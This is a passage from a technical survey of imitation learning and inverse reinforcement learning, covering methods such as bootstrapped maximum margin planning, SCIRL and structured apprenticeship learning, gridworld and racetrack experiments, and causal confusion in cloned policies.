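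Boularias and Chaib-Draa point out that this average can be badly wrong when there are few demonstrations. It also stops where the recordings stop, while the algorithms calculate the learner's frequencies over an unlimited horizon. With γ = 0.99, a 20-step demonstration covers only 18% of the total discounted weight. The average also ignores the dynamics, even when the learner knows them. If braking fails half the time at high speed but happened to work in every recording, the average includes none of the consequences of failure.

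A feature that occurs only in unvisited states gets an estimated frequency of zero, whether the expert was avoiding it or didn't come across it in these runs.

Errors in the frequencies lead to errors in the reward. Boularias and Chaib-Draa proved that as the estimation error goes to zero, MMP's weights approach those it would find from exact frequencies. But without the step that shrinks the weights, a small error can change them a lot. The estimated frequencies are reliable if the demonstrations cover all the states or the dynamics are nearly deterministic. In gridworlds where moves sometimes failed, MMP and LPAL collected almost no reward when given ten demonstrations.

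### Completing the expert's policy by planning

To fix this, Boularias and Chaib-Draa assumed that the expert is deterministic and close to optimal, and that the learner knows the dynamics. For any given weights, the learner can then work out what the expert would do elsewhere. It fixes the expert's recorded action in every visited state and plans the best actions for the rest. Their modified version of MMP minimises

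max over all π of [w·v(π) + bonus(π)] − max over π in Π_E of w·v(π) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

Here w·v(π) is the value of π under the current weights, and the bonus is added for departures from the expert's recorded actions. Π_E is the set of policies that agree with the expert in all visited states, and λ controls how strongly the weights shrink. The original MMP uses the estimate w·v̂ instead of the second maximum.

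Both policies now have exact frequencies over the same horizon, and the calculation includes features that never appear in the recordings. Each round takes about twice as much computation because the learner has to plan two policies.

The bigger problem is that the objective is no longer convex. Each maximum is convex in the weights, but the difference between two convex functions may have many local minima. The learner also uses the current weights to guess what the expert would do in unvisited states, so comparing this completed expert policy with the best unrestricted policy may not correct a bad guess. Suppose a side road leads to a region that no demonstration visited. If the weights make the region attractive, both policies go there from the unvisited states nearby, and if the weights make it unattractive, both avoid it. The policies agree in either case, so the learner has no reason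 to change the weights.

Boularias and Chaib-Draa proved that the number of local minima is at most the number of actions raised to the power of the number of unvisited states. For ten demonstrations on the larger racetrack, this bound again has nearly 4,000 digits. The true count may be far smaller, since a few features can't make every policy optimal. If the demonstrations cover every state, the cost function is convex again. They also proved that if some weights make the expert's policy the only optimal one, a multiple of those weights is a local minimum, at least when λ is zero. The search isn't guaranteed to end at that minimum, but in their simulations the modified MMP came close to the expert on both racetracks.

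The modified LPAL is more cautious. For each feature, it takes the expert's frequency to be the highest that any policy in Π_E could reach. The guarantee still holds, but there may be no single policy that reaches all these frequencies, so the learner may pursue features the expert didn't want.

In their 2013 paper on learning from few examples, Boularias and Chaib-draa also planned the optimal policy for a learned reward and used that policy to generate more training examples.

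### Giving a classifier the expected future

IRL algorithms such as MMP are slow because they have to plan a new policy every time the weights change. Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, avoided this in 2012 with an algorithm called SCIRL. It trains an ordinary classifier but changes its inputs. For each state s and action a, the input is the list of features that the expert would be expected to meet, with later steps discounted, after taking a in s and then following its usual policy:

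μ(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

A linear classifier scores each action by θ·μ(s, a) and picks the action with the highest score. If the reward of a state is θ·φ(s), this score is the expected total reward for taking a and then following the expert, by the same exchange of sums as before. The weights the classifier learns are therefore also the weights of a reward function. The learner then has to plan only once, when it uses that reward function to choose actions.

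SCIRL keeps the simplicity of classification but avoids Boularias's objection to it, because its inputs describe what follows each action. These inputs are hard to calculate because the demonstrations show what followed the expert's action but not what would have followed the others. When no model or other recordings are available, Klein and colleagues assume that a wrong action only delays the expert's progress by one step, so its expected features are γ times those of the right action.

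This assumption limits what the reward can express. Under it, the two scores contain the same sum, multiplied by γ in one of them, so the classifier can score the expert's action higher only by making that sum positive. If no feature is ever negative, training raises the weights of features the expert later met and leaves the others at zero. An obstacle the expert carefully avoided therefore gets the same weight as a stretch of road it never happened to use.

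Klein and colleagues proved that the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward, with an average shortfall of at most

C/(1−γ) × [ε_μ + 2γ ε_c R_max/(1−γ)].

Here ε_c is the classifier's error rate, R_max is the largest magnitude of the learned reward, and ε_μ reflects errors in estimating the expected features. C depends on how much more often other policies could visit a state than the expert does. If some policy can reach a state that the expert never visits, as is usually the case when demonstrations are incomplete, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

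SCIRL did well on a simulated three-lane highway. The 729 features recorded only which combination of car position, speed and nearest traffic applied. Klein and colleagues measured performance from random starting states, including ones the expert rarely met. Given about ten recorded steps, SCIRL outperformed the plain classifier given 400. With about 100, it matched an IRL algorithm that used the exact dynamics and took roughly 100 times as long. The comparison with the classifier is somewhat uneven, because planning with SCIRL's reward requires information about the dynamics that the classifier never used.

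### Rewarding equal actions in neighbouring states

A designer may also measure the reward features badly. A robot that looks at an object from one side sees a noisy and incomplete surface, so features meant to identify a handle may be wrong at many points. The structured apprenticeship learning of Boularias and colleagues compensates by using neighbouring states. The designer supplies a graph that links states expected to need the same action, such as nearby points on the object. The method then gives each policy a probability proportional to

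exp[w·v(π) + λ n(π)],

where n(π) is the number of linked pairs of states in which π takes the same action, and λ is now the weight on this agreement. The learner estimates both w and λ from the demonstrations. In one gridworld, λ came out at 0.28. Agreeing with all four neighbours was then worth 1.12, almost as much as the 1.2 points for a step in the goal.

The method combines nearest-neighbour classification with planning. It becomes a form of maximum entropy IRL when λ is zero, and a classifier that smooths its labels across the graph when γ is zero. In a follow-up, *Algorithms for Learning Markov Field Policies*, Boularias, Krömer and Peters point out that a misleading graph should do little harm, because fitting the demonstrations will then make the weight on agreement small. But a single weight applies to the whole graph, so the learner also smooths over places where neighbouring states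 need different actions. When the features had little or no noise, the method did slightly worse than maximum entropy IRL.

It also takes a lot of computation to train. Normalising the probabilities means summing over every policy, and a grid of 250 cells with four actions has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ policies. Boularias and colleagues considered only the 751 policies that differed from the demonstration in at most one cell. Training still took 173 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for maximum entropy IRL.

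In a simulated grasping task, the robot learned from six successful grasps of one object by its handle and then had to grasp other objects. Structured apprenticeship learning found the handles more reliably than maximum entropy IRL or classifiers with or without the graph. Planning helped because a point that looks like a handle is useless if the fingers would hit the object while closing, and the classifiers did not account for that later step.

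### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

The main objection to IRL is that demonstrations don't determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any expert's behaviour. Less trivial rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well but differ in the values they give unvisited states.

Suppose a corridor has exit A three steps to the left of the starting point and exit B eight steps to the right. The expert always leaves by A. Let γ be 0.9 and let A be worth 10 points, so that walking to A is worth 7.3 at the start. The expert's choice is optimal as long as B is worth less than 16.9 points. Now suppose the learner starts one step from B and ten steps from A. If B is worth less than 3.9 points, the learner should walk to A, and if B is worth more, it should leave by B. More demonstrations from the original starting point would not determine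 which exit the learner should take, but one from the new starting point would narrow the range of possible values for B.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing ways of choosing among such rewards into three main groups. "Best-case" methods pick any reward that explains the expert, which works only if that reward happens to generalise like the true one. "Worst-case" methods choose the policy that minimises the largest possible loss, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. "On-average" methods minimise the average loss over all rewards that fit. The paper classes MMP's margin as a heuristic, justified mainly for imitation in the original setting.

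Averaging is easy because value is linear in the reward. The policy with the smallest average loss is the best policy for the average reward. But the average depends on which rewards the designer considers possible. If B could be worth anything from 0 to 16.9 points with equal probability, its average is about 8.5 and the learner should leave by B. If the range instead starts at −20, the average is about −1.5 and the learner should walk to A.

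Bayesian IRL commonly gives equal weight to every reward between −1 and 1. This looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli proved that it can favour some policies over others before the learner has seen any demonstrations, because more of these rewards make them optimal. They replaced it with a set of rewards in which every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share. For a deterministic, optimal expert, the average of the rewards in this set that fit the demonstrations has a simple form, after rescaling:

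- 1 for the expert's action in a visited state
- 0 for any other action in a visited state
- 1/A for every action in an unvisited state, where A is the number of actions.

On the racetrack, which has five actions, every action in an unvisited state earns 0.2 points, while copying the expert in a visited state earns 1. The planner can therefore earn more by returning to visited states and copying the expert there. The dynamics determine the way back, and the reward does not depend on what the expert was trying to achieve.

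The estimate of this reward is exact once the demonstrations include every state the expert can reach. If there are 200 such states and the rarest appears in 1% of runs, then by Lazzati and Metelli's bound about 830 demonstrations are enough to be 95% sure of including them all, provided the runs are long enough.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show that the resulting policy imitates the expert quite literally. In one, an expert on a 10 by 10 grid moved right for a few steps and then stopped. When they reversed the controls, so that "right" moved the agent left, the planned policy still tended to repeat the expert's commands in the states where the expert had given them. Someone who thought the expert was heading for a particular cell would have pressed "left" to reach it.

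This behaviour follows from treating the reward of every state and action as a separate unknown, so that a demonstration in one state gives no information about the reward in another. Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features instead lets the learner apply what it infers in one state to others. If the expert detours around one muddy patch, the learner lowers the weight on mud, and the planner avoids mud everywhere, including in unvisited states. As with a classifier, the designer's choice of features determines how the learner generalises, but the choice now concerns what the expert wants.

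### Matching features without settling on a reward

A learner can avoid choosing among rewards by matching the expert's feature frequencies, because it then achieves the expert's value under all possible reward weights. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) does this by trial and error, without known dynamics or hand-made features. As the learner practises, it trains a network to predict the next state and uses the network's internal description of the present state as its features. It then subtracts its own feature frequencies from the expert's and uses the differences as temporary reward weights for its next policy update. MMP also adjusts its weights by such differences, but it adds them up into a lasting reward and plans a complete policy each time.

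The method doesn't need the expert's actions, so it could in principle learn from video. Jain and colleagues tested it on ten simulated movement tasks with one demonstration each and a million steps of practice. Its average score was 16% higher than its competitors', and it beat behaviour cloning, which did see the actions. A single demonstration was probably enough because the simulated bodies move almost deterministically. Near-determinism is one of the conditions under which Boularias and Chaib-Draa expect averaged frequencies to work. The method can still fail to explore, since practice only helps in the states the learner reaches.

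*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) proves how much data this kind of learning needs. The learner sees only the features of the expert's states and actions, but it can practise in the MDP. The paper assumes that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. To come within ε of the expert's value, the algorithm needs on the order of W²H²/ε² expert examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where W limits the size of the weights and H is 1/(1−γ). The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but the guarantee covers only runs from the same starting distribution. A learner that matched frequencies from the middle of the corridor wouldn't know from them which exit to take when it starts beside B.

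The learner also can't work out from the expert's features alone how to produce them. Moulin and colleagues proved that even with unlimited expert data, any algorithm needs at least on the order of dH²/ε² practice runs in the worst case, where d is the number of features. Learning from recordings alone is therefore impossible in this setting, but behaviour cloning can do it because its recordings include the expert's actions.

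## Experiments in small simulated worlds

A nearest-neighbour classifier, a comparison of dynamics and an inferred reward can lead to different actions in the same unvisited state. On a real road, checking which action is right would require putting the expert driver back in that exact situation. In a small simulated world, the experimenter sets the reward and can calculate the best action in every state, including those absent from the demonstrations.

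Experiments usually compute the expert's policy by *value iteration*, which starts with a value of zero for every state. Each round replaces a state's value with the highest total that any action gives, where the total is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With γ = 0.99, 459 rounds reduce the error to 1% of its starting size. On a grid of 2,304 cells with four moves, each leading to at most five cells, this takes about 21 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a second. The learner then receives a few recorded runs of the resulting policy.

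Experimenters usually score the learner by the reward it collects rather than by how often it agrees with the expert. For example, a learner heading for the opposite corner of an open grid can go right first or up first, and it would be misleading to count one of these as an error.

### Ten demonstrations on an open grid

Boularias used square grids with sides of 16, 24, 32 and 48 cells. A robot started in one corner and moved one cell at a time, but 30% of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Boularias divided each grid into regions and gave all the cells in a region the same reward, which was zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The learner was given the dynamics and a map of the regions, but not the rewards. It received ten demonstrations, of 50 steps each on the two smallest grids, 100 on the next and 200 on the largest.

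Every method supplied input to the same IRL algorithm, LPAL, which takes as input how often the expert visits each region. Most methods filled in the expert's policy for the unvisited cells, and one baseline did this with random actions. Boularias then calculated the completed policy's visit frequencies from the dynamics and gave them to LPAL, which produced the policy that was scored. Another baseline did not fill in the policy and instead averaged the frequencies in the recordings. The table gives the average reward per step over 1,000 runs for half of the twelve settings. Manhattan distance is the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells.

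| Grid | Regions | Expert | Soft local homomorphism | Nearest neighbours, Manhattan | Nearest neighbours, straight-line | Random actions in unvisited cells | Averages from the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.4672 | 0.4663 | 0.4635 | 0.4672 | 0.3825 | 0.0380 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.3988 | 0.4053 | 0.4062 | 0.3915 | 0.3672 | 0.0555 |
| 24 × 24 | 576 | 0.3568 | 0.3489 | 0.2814 | 0.3114 | 0.2814 | 0.0439 |
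| 32 × 32 | 256 | 0.5773 | 0.5726 | 0.5729 | 0.5730 | 0.5118 | 0.0556 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 0.6751 | 0.6732 | 0.6653 | 0.6732 | 0.6234 | 0.0141 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 0.4950 | 0.4876 | 0.4330 | 0.4913 | 0.4640 | 0.0528 |

Nearest neighbours usually does about as well as the expert because the grid has no obstacles. The expert is heading for a rewarding region, so the right move is mostly the same in adjacent cells. Comparing the dynamics adds little here. Boularias compared neighbourhoods only one step wide, and on the smallest grid 196 of the 256 cells are away from the edge and have identical neighbourhoods. For those cells, the homomorphism method uses the closest visited cells, much as nearest neighbours does.

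In the first row, the random baseline reaches 82% of the expert's score. Switching from recorded averages to the homomorphism method raises the score by 0.43, while switching to random guesses raises it by 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the dynamics to calculate the frequencies and does not depend on good guesses about unvisited cells.

Boularias attributes the failure of the recorded averages to the small number of demonstrations, and says they did worse than random guesses because the demonstrations have a finite horizon. A 50-step run contains only about 40% of the total discounted weight. But the horizon can't fully explain the worse-than-random results, because the 200-step recordings on the largest grid contain 87% of the weight and still led to a score of 0.0141, compared with 0.6234 for random guesses.

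Small differences in the table mean little. Two methods outscore the expert in the second row. This can happen because the expert maximises discounted reward over an unlimited run, while the table gives plain averages over short runs, and chance also plays a part. The larger gaps appear in two of the four settings where every cell is its own region. With such regions, LPAL has to match the expert's visits cell by cell, so a wrong guess about a single cell matters more. In those two settings, the homomorphism method stayed within about 2% of the expert, while Manhattan neighbours did no better than random guesses.

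Boularias also tried a regression that modelled the expert's visits as a quadratic function of a cell's two coordinates. It did worse than random guesses in nine of the twelve settings because the quadratic formula was unsuitable. The features were adequate, since the coordinates are the whole state on this grid, so the best action is a function of them, and nearest neighbours used them successfully. Boularias gives a different explanation in the thesis, that the two coordinates alone cannot explain the expert's actions.

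### Racetracks, where neighbouring states need different actions

The racetracks are a harder test because a state includes the car's speed as well as its position. On the track with 5,900 states, where every run starts from the same place, the learner received 2 to 12 demonstrations. On the track with 5,100 states, where the starting position is random, it received 10 to 100 demonstrations of 40 steps each.

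In the driving experiment, the policies completed by nearest neighbours and the homomorphism method controlled the car directly. Boularias had also tried passing these policies to LPAL, as on the grids, but this gave worse results. LPAL did well only when it received the expert's complete policy.

A run that reaches the finish on its twentieth step without leaving the road averages about 15 points per step. A car that stays on the road but never finishes averages 5, and one stuck against the edge averages 0. Boularias's curves show that, on both tracks, the homomorphism method earned much more reward than nearest neighbours, needed far fewer steps to finish and left the road much less often.

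Two states on a racetrack can be one step apart and still need different actions. Braking at high speed works only half the time, so a car with room for three attempts before a wall fails to slow down in 12.5% of cases, and a car with room for two fails in 25%. Copying "keep going" from a state one step further back therefore raises the risk of hitting the edge, which stops the car completely and makes it build up speed again. The homomorphism method can instead copy braking from another place on the track where the expert faced a wall at the same speed.

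The result supports Boularias's claim that a learner should consider what follows a state, but the experiment compared the homomorphism method with only one kind of classifier. That classifier had no feature for the distance to the wall in the direction of travel. With such a feature, it would treat a car approaching one wall as similar to a car approaching another, and braking would transfer without comparing dynamics. Boularias didn't test this, so the racetrack results don't show that a classifier with well-chosen features would fail.

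### Inferring the reward in the same worlds

Boularias and Chaib-Draa used the grids and racetracks to test two versions each of maximum margin planning and LPAL. The original versions used average frequencies from the recordings, while the *bootstrapped* versions completed the expert's policy by planning. The grid results are again the average reward per step after ten demonstrations.

| Grid | Regions | Expert | Nearest neighbours | MMP, original | MMP, bootstrapped | LPAL, original | LPAL, bootstrapped |
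|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 0.4672 | 0.4635 | 0.0000 | 0.4678 | 0.0380 | 0.1572 |
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 0.5281 | 0.5198 | 0.0000 | 0.5252 | 0.0255 | 0.4351 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.3988 | 0.4062 | 0.0537 | 0.3828 | 0.0555 | 0.1706 |
| 24 × 24 | 144 | 0.5916 | 0.5876 | 0.0122 | 0.5252 | 0.0400 | 0.4432 |

Bootstrapping raised MMP's reward from almost nothing to between 89% and 100% of the expert's. It helped LPAL less, because bootstrapped LPAL can pursue features that earn no reward. The homomorphism method gave LPAL more useful frequencies, with a score of 0.4663 in the first setting, compared with 0.1572 for bootstrapping.

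On these open grids, inferring a reward had no clear advantage over copying the nearest recorded action. On the 24 by 24 grid with 576 regions, it did much worse: bootstrapped MMP scored 0.0514 and nearest neighbours 0.2814. Each feature on that grid describes a single cell, so the demonstrations provide no evidence about the reward of any unvisited cell. Nearest neighbours can still use the fact that neighbouring cells tend to need the same action, which MMP doesn't take into account.

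Some of the published figures conflict. With 64 regions on the 24 by 24 grid, the expert scores 0.5210 in the paper, well below the 0.6334 for nearest neighbours, although the expert is supposed to be optimal. In Boularias's thesis, the expert scores 0.6407 in one table and 0.5210 in another. With 576 regions, the expert scores 0.3102 in the paper and either 0.3568 or 0.0849 in the thesis. The robot's moves fail 10% of the time in the paper and 30% in the thesis, even though many of the scores are identical to four decimal places. Comparisons with the expert are therefore unreliable for 64 and 576 regions, but the conflicts are too small to explain the failure of the original MMP and LPAL.

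On the racetrack with a fixed start, the original MMP did well, because a few demonstrations covered most of the states the car could reach. It failed on the track with random starts, where the car could reach every state. Bootstrapped MMP was nearly optimal on both. Neither version of LPAL did well on either track, and nearest neighbours again performed poorly. Boularias plotted bootstrapped MMP and the homomorphism method on separate graphs, so it's hard to tell which drove better.

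### Half a track without demonstrations

In most of these tests, the learner starts where the expert started and stays close to the recorded paths. On Boularias's third racetrack, which has 10,000 states, the demonstrations cover only the upper half of the road, but the test starts in the lower half. The car earns 1 point per step for driving on the right-hand side and 10 for finishing, and loses 1 for driving on the grass.

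The basic features were the finish line, the grass, driving off the road and the lane number. From these, bootstrapped MMP inferred a high reward for lane 1, the uppermost lane, where the expert had driven. But lane 1 doesn't exist in the lower half. The three lanes there had equal rewards, so the planner took the shortest path.

Boularias then added the predictive features mentioned earlier, which are generated automatically from the dynamics and the basic features. MMP gave a high weight to one that measures whether accelerating sideways would take the car onto the grass. Accelerating sideways from the right-hand lane would do so in both halves, and the car kept to the right in the lower half too.

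The two cases used the same planner, demonstrations and dynamics, and differed only in how the reward was described. On the open grids, where the demonstrations already covered all the valuable regions, the extra features made little difference. In the first setting, the score was 0.4424 with them and 0.4678 without them.

### Classification against IRL on random MDPs

Grids and tracks have a geometry that favours some methods over others. *Learning from Demonstrations* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2013) avoided this by using 100 randomly generated MDPs, each with 50 to 100 states and 5 to 10 actions. Each action led to two to five randomly chosen states, so no state was near another in any useful sense. The learner received one expert run of 50 to 500 steps, and Piot and colleagues repeated the test with 100 different runs for each MDP and run length.

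The experiments compared a large-margin classifier with two IRL algorithms, SCIRL and relative entropy IRL, which also used 50 short runs of random actions. A standard planning program then used the exact dynamics to find the best policy for each inferred reward.

Which method did better depended on the expert's reward. The classifier did well when Piot and colleagues drew a separate random reward for every action in every state. The best action then depends heavily on its immediate reward, so planning ahead matters less. IRL did much better when only a few actions earned a reward, or when the reward depended only on the state. Its advantage was clearer still when they changed the dynamics after training, because a planner can compute a new policy from the same reward, while a classifier's policy is fixed.

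Their theoretical bounds had suggested the opposite, that estimating a reward only adds errors, but these bounds are very loose. With γ = 0.99, the classifier's bound allows the largest possible loss once the classifier disagrees with the expert in 1% of cases.

The study makes Boularias's claim more specific. What follows a state matters most when rewards are rare or delayed, as on a racetrack where the main reward is at the finish line. But a learner may not need IRL to take this into account. Melo and Lopes found that their classifier, which uses a distance derived from the MDP, generalised about as well as IRL methods and needed much less computation while acting.

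### Unreliable features

All the IRL experiments so far gave the learner accurate features. Boularias and colleagues used grids of 10 by 25 cells to test what happens when some features are wrong. One feature marks the goal, and each step there earns 1 point. The other marks hazards such as holes or slippery floors, and each step on a hazard loses 20 points. The robot moves in a random direction 5% of the time.

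Boularias and colleagues trained structured apprenticeship learning, which favours taking the same action in neighbouring cells, and maximum entropy IRL on the same optimal policy. Both methods inferred the rewards fairly accurately. Each gave the goal a reward of 1.2, while structured apprenticeship learning gave the hazards −18.0 and maximum entropy IRL gave them −20.7. The researchers then tested both methods on two other grids, each with two large hazard regions. They replaced the hazard readings of up to half the cells with random values between 0 and 0.2, and averaged the true reward over 100,000 runs of 50 steps.

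Even small false readings can mislead a planner. Maximum entropy IRL assigns a penalty of about 2.1 points to an average false reading of 0.1. A two-step detour loses 2.4 points of time in the goal, so under the learned reward it scores better than crossing any harmless cell with a reading above 0.116, as about 42% of the false readings are. With many noisy cells, the robot spent most of its time avoiding them.

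Structured apprenticeship learning did much better at high noise levels because it discourages changes of direction around single cells. It did slightly worse than maximum entropy IRL at low noise levels, so Boularias and colleagues recommend it only when the noise is significant. It also planned more slowly, taking 0.58 and 1.7 seconds on the two test grids, compared with 0.4 and 1.05.

### Jumping over an obstacle seen as pixels

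Agarwal and colleagues tested their metric on a simple game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle, and gave the learner only an image of the game. The game has 286 versions, one for each combination of 26 obstacle positions and 11 floor heights. The learner trained on one optimal run in each of 18 versions, so it saw many examples of moving right but only 18 jumps. They then tested it on the other 268 versions.

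The experiment used three arrangements of the training versions. The "wide" arrangement spread them out, so most test versions lay between training ones. The "narrow" arrangement kept them close together, so the learner had to extrapolate. The third arrangement was random. The table shows the percentage of test versions solved, averaged over 100 training runs. "Random filters" refers to RandConv, a form of data augmentation that passes each training image through a random filter to change its colours and textures.

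| Method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 17.8 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Copying actions by bisimulation distance | 17.9 | 17.9 | 30.9 |
| Policy similarity | 33.6 | 9.3 | 37.7 |
| Random filters | 50.7 | 33.7 | 71.3 |
| Random filters and bisimulation | 41.4 | 17.4 | 33.4 |
| Random filters and policy similarity | 87.0 | 52.4 | 83.4 |

In the wide arrangement, adding policy similarity to the random filters increased the number of versions solved from about 136 to 233. The 87.0% may be slightly inflated, because Agarwal and colleagues tuned the methods on 54 unseen versions from this arrangement. They kept the same settings for the other two, where policy similarity also helped. In the narrow arrangement, the learner still solved only versions close to those it had trained on, and policy similarity gave no benefit without the filters.

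Bisimulation did badly, even in the version that copies actions directly, which had access to the dynamics and rewards of the test tasks. A learner wouldn't normally have this access. Bisimulation does badly because it compares rewards, and the expected reward from jumping depends on where the obstacle is. The version combined with random filters matched states at the same distance from the start, even though the right moment to jump depends on the distance to the obstacle.

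The score depended on both the similarity metric and the training procedure. When Agarwal and colleagues kept the policy similarity metric but replaced their training procedure with one that made the network reproduce the metric's distances, the score in the wide arrangement fell from 87.0% to 17.5%. When they kept their procedure but used a bisimulation metric, the score was 23.1%. Random filters alone scored 50.7%, so a badly chosen metric or training procedure can be worse than using neither.

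Another version of the task had red and green obstacles, and the block had to jump over red ones and hit green ones. Here, random filters made generalisation to new red obstacles worse, because they taught the network to ignore colour. The training method itself created aliasing, since two images that needed different actions ended up with nearly the same features. Policy similarity did better because it separates states that require different actions, and adding it to the random filters reversed some of the harm.

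Finally, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the similarities from policies that took the wrong action up to 40% of the time, and the results hardly changed. Only completely random policies made generalisation worse. But the network was still trained to imitate the optimal actions, so this doesn't show how well the method would work if the expert made mistakes.

### Known dynamics and a perfect expert

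The largest of these worlds has 10,000 states. ALVINN's camera image had 960 pixels, so even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10²⁸⁹ possible images. Value iteration and the search for local homomorphisms both go through the states one by one, so neither can work on such images without a much shorter description of the state. The jumping task used images, but its solution depends on a single distance.

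Many of the successful learners also had the exact dynamics. The homomorphism method used them to compare states, and bootstrapped MMP and the IRL algorithms on the random MDPs used them to plan. The large-margin classifier on the random MDPs did not use the dynamics, so part of the difference in scores comes from having more information. The advantage of using the dynamics would be smaller for a robot that had to estimate them from data.

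Using a computed expert also favours IRL. On the grids, the expert acted optimally for a reward that was exactly a weighted sum of the learner's features, as IRL algorithms assume. A human driver may take a familiar route instead of the best one, or avoid a street for a reason not captured in the features. A classifier can copy either habit wherever its features identify the situation, but IRL has to fit a reward that accounts for the habit, and may then apply the wrong reward to every unvisited state.

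## Tests that alter the scene to find which cues a policy uses

ALVINN's reliance on the ditch was discovered only because the van happened to drive back the other way. Researchers now deliberately alter one thing in the scene, such as the camera's position or the colour of the table, and check whether the policy still acts correctly.

These tests check whether a policy relies on the wrong cue when more than one cue fits the demonstrations. ALVINN's camera image contained the road, but steering by the ditch fitted the demonstrations just as well, and the network learned to steer by the ditch. This fault differs from aliasing, where the features lack something that the expert's choice depends on.

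### A brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images showing the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well. The other network has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light comes on only after someone brakes.

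Suppose the camera records 20 images a second, the light lags one image behind the brake, and a one-minute recording contains one stop. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in two of the 1,200 images, the first image of braking and the first image after braking ends. The rule agrees with the driver 99.8% of the time, but a car following it would never brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

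The pedestrian is a cause of the driver's action, while the light is a *nuisance variable*, which correlates with the action but doesn't influence it. Mistaking one for the other is called *causal confusion*, and its telltale symptom is that a policy performs worse when given more information.

To produce this symptom deliberately, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill; a one-legged hopping robot; and the Atari games *Pong*, *Enduro* and *UpNDown*. One policy received the usual state plus the previous action, which appeared in the games as a number in the corner of the image. A second policy received only the usual state. The previous action is the expert's in the demonstrations, but the policy's own when the policy runs by itself.

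Both policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but the policy with the record needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never reached it. In *Pong*, it predicted the expert's held-out actions better than the other policy did but still scored lower.

A driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, showed the same pattern. Giving the policy a history of the car's positions improved its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 0.989 to 0.834. But its distance score fell from 268.95 to 144.92, and its average number of collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49.

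### Finding the causes by experiment

Correlations in the recordings don't show which variables cause the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's current action, while the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. All three variables failed a standard statistical test of whether a variable still carries information once the previous state and action are known. Each carried less than 0.03 bits, because the car's previous state almost entirely determines its next one.

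De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner experiment, in four steps:

1. Train a single network while hiding a random subset of the variables from it each time and telling it which ones are hidden. The network then contains a separate policy for every subset.
2. Run the policy for one subset through a whole episode, and record the total reward.
3. Estimate how much each variable adds to the reward when the policy can see it, using linear regression on all the episodes so far.
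4. Use these estimates to choose the next subset, repeat, and finally keep the subset with the best estimate.

The regression is necessary because the number of subsets doubles with each variable. MountainCar's three variables have only eight subsets. For *Pong*, the researchers compressed each image into 30 numbers, which have about a billion subsets, but the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant.

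In MountainCar and the hopping task, the method identified the correct causes after tens of episodes, and the reward came close to that of the policy without the record. In *Pong*, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number in the corner.

If no reward is available, the learner can ask the expert instead. It runs a mixture of the policies, asks the expert about the states where they disagree most, and keeps the subset of cues whose policy best predicts the answers. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in the hopping task to reach similar rewards. Asking the expert didn't help in the Atari games.

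The method also needs each variable to describe one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three variables by rotating them, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested the remedy only on tasks where they had added the nuisance variable themselves. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) removed the need for both rewards and expert queries by having the learner choose the system's starting state. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm never hides a variable that influences the expert, and they applied it to two simple control tasks.

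### Policies that repeat their last action

A policy can infer its last action without a record of it, for example by comparing two successive camera images. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light. If the driver brakes for 100 steps and then accelerates for 100, a policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once in those 200 steps, but a car driven by that policy would never leave the light.

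Wen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in six simulated robots. The policies saw only the joint positions at the current and previous steps, so they needed the earlier observation to tell how fast the joints were moving. The researchers trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its last nine actions. The cloned policies were more predictable than the expert on every robot. For the hopping robot, the squared prediction error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. A two-legged walker controlled by a cloned policy fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some cloned policies never got a running robot moving.

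Their remedy adds an opponent to the training. The opponent is trained to reconstruct the previous action from the policy's internal features, and the policy is penalised for features that make this easy. Removing all information about the previous action would do harm, because consecutive actions are similar. The opponent therefore also receives the expert's current action, so the policy reduces its penalty only by removing information about the previous action that the current one doesn't already contain. A further penalty limits how much information the features carry overall.

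| Robot | Present observation only | Two observations | Two observations and the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
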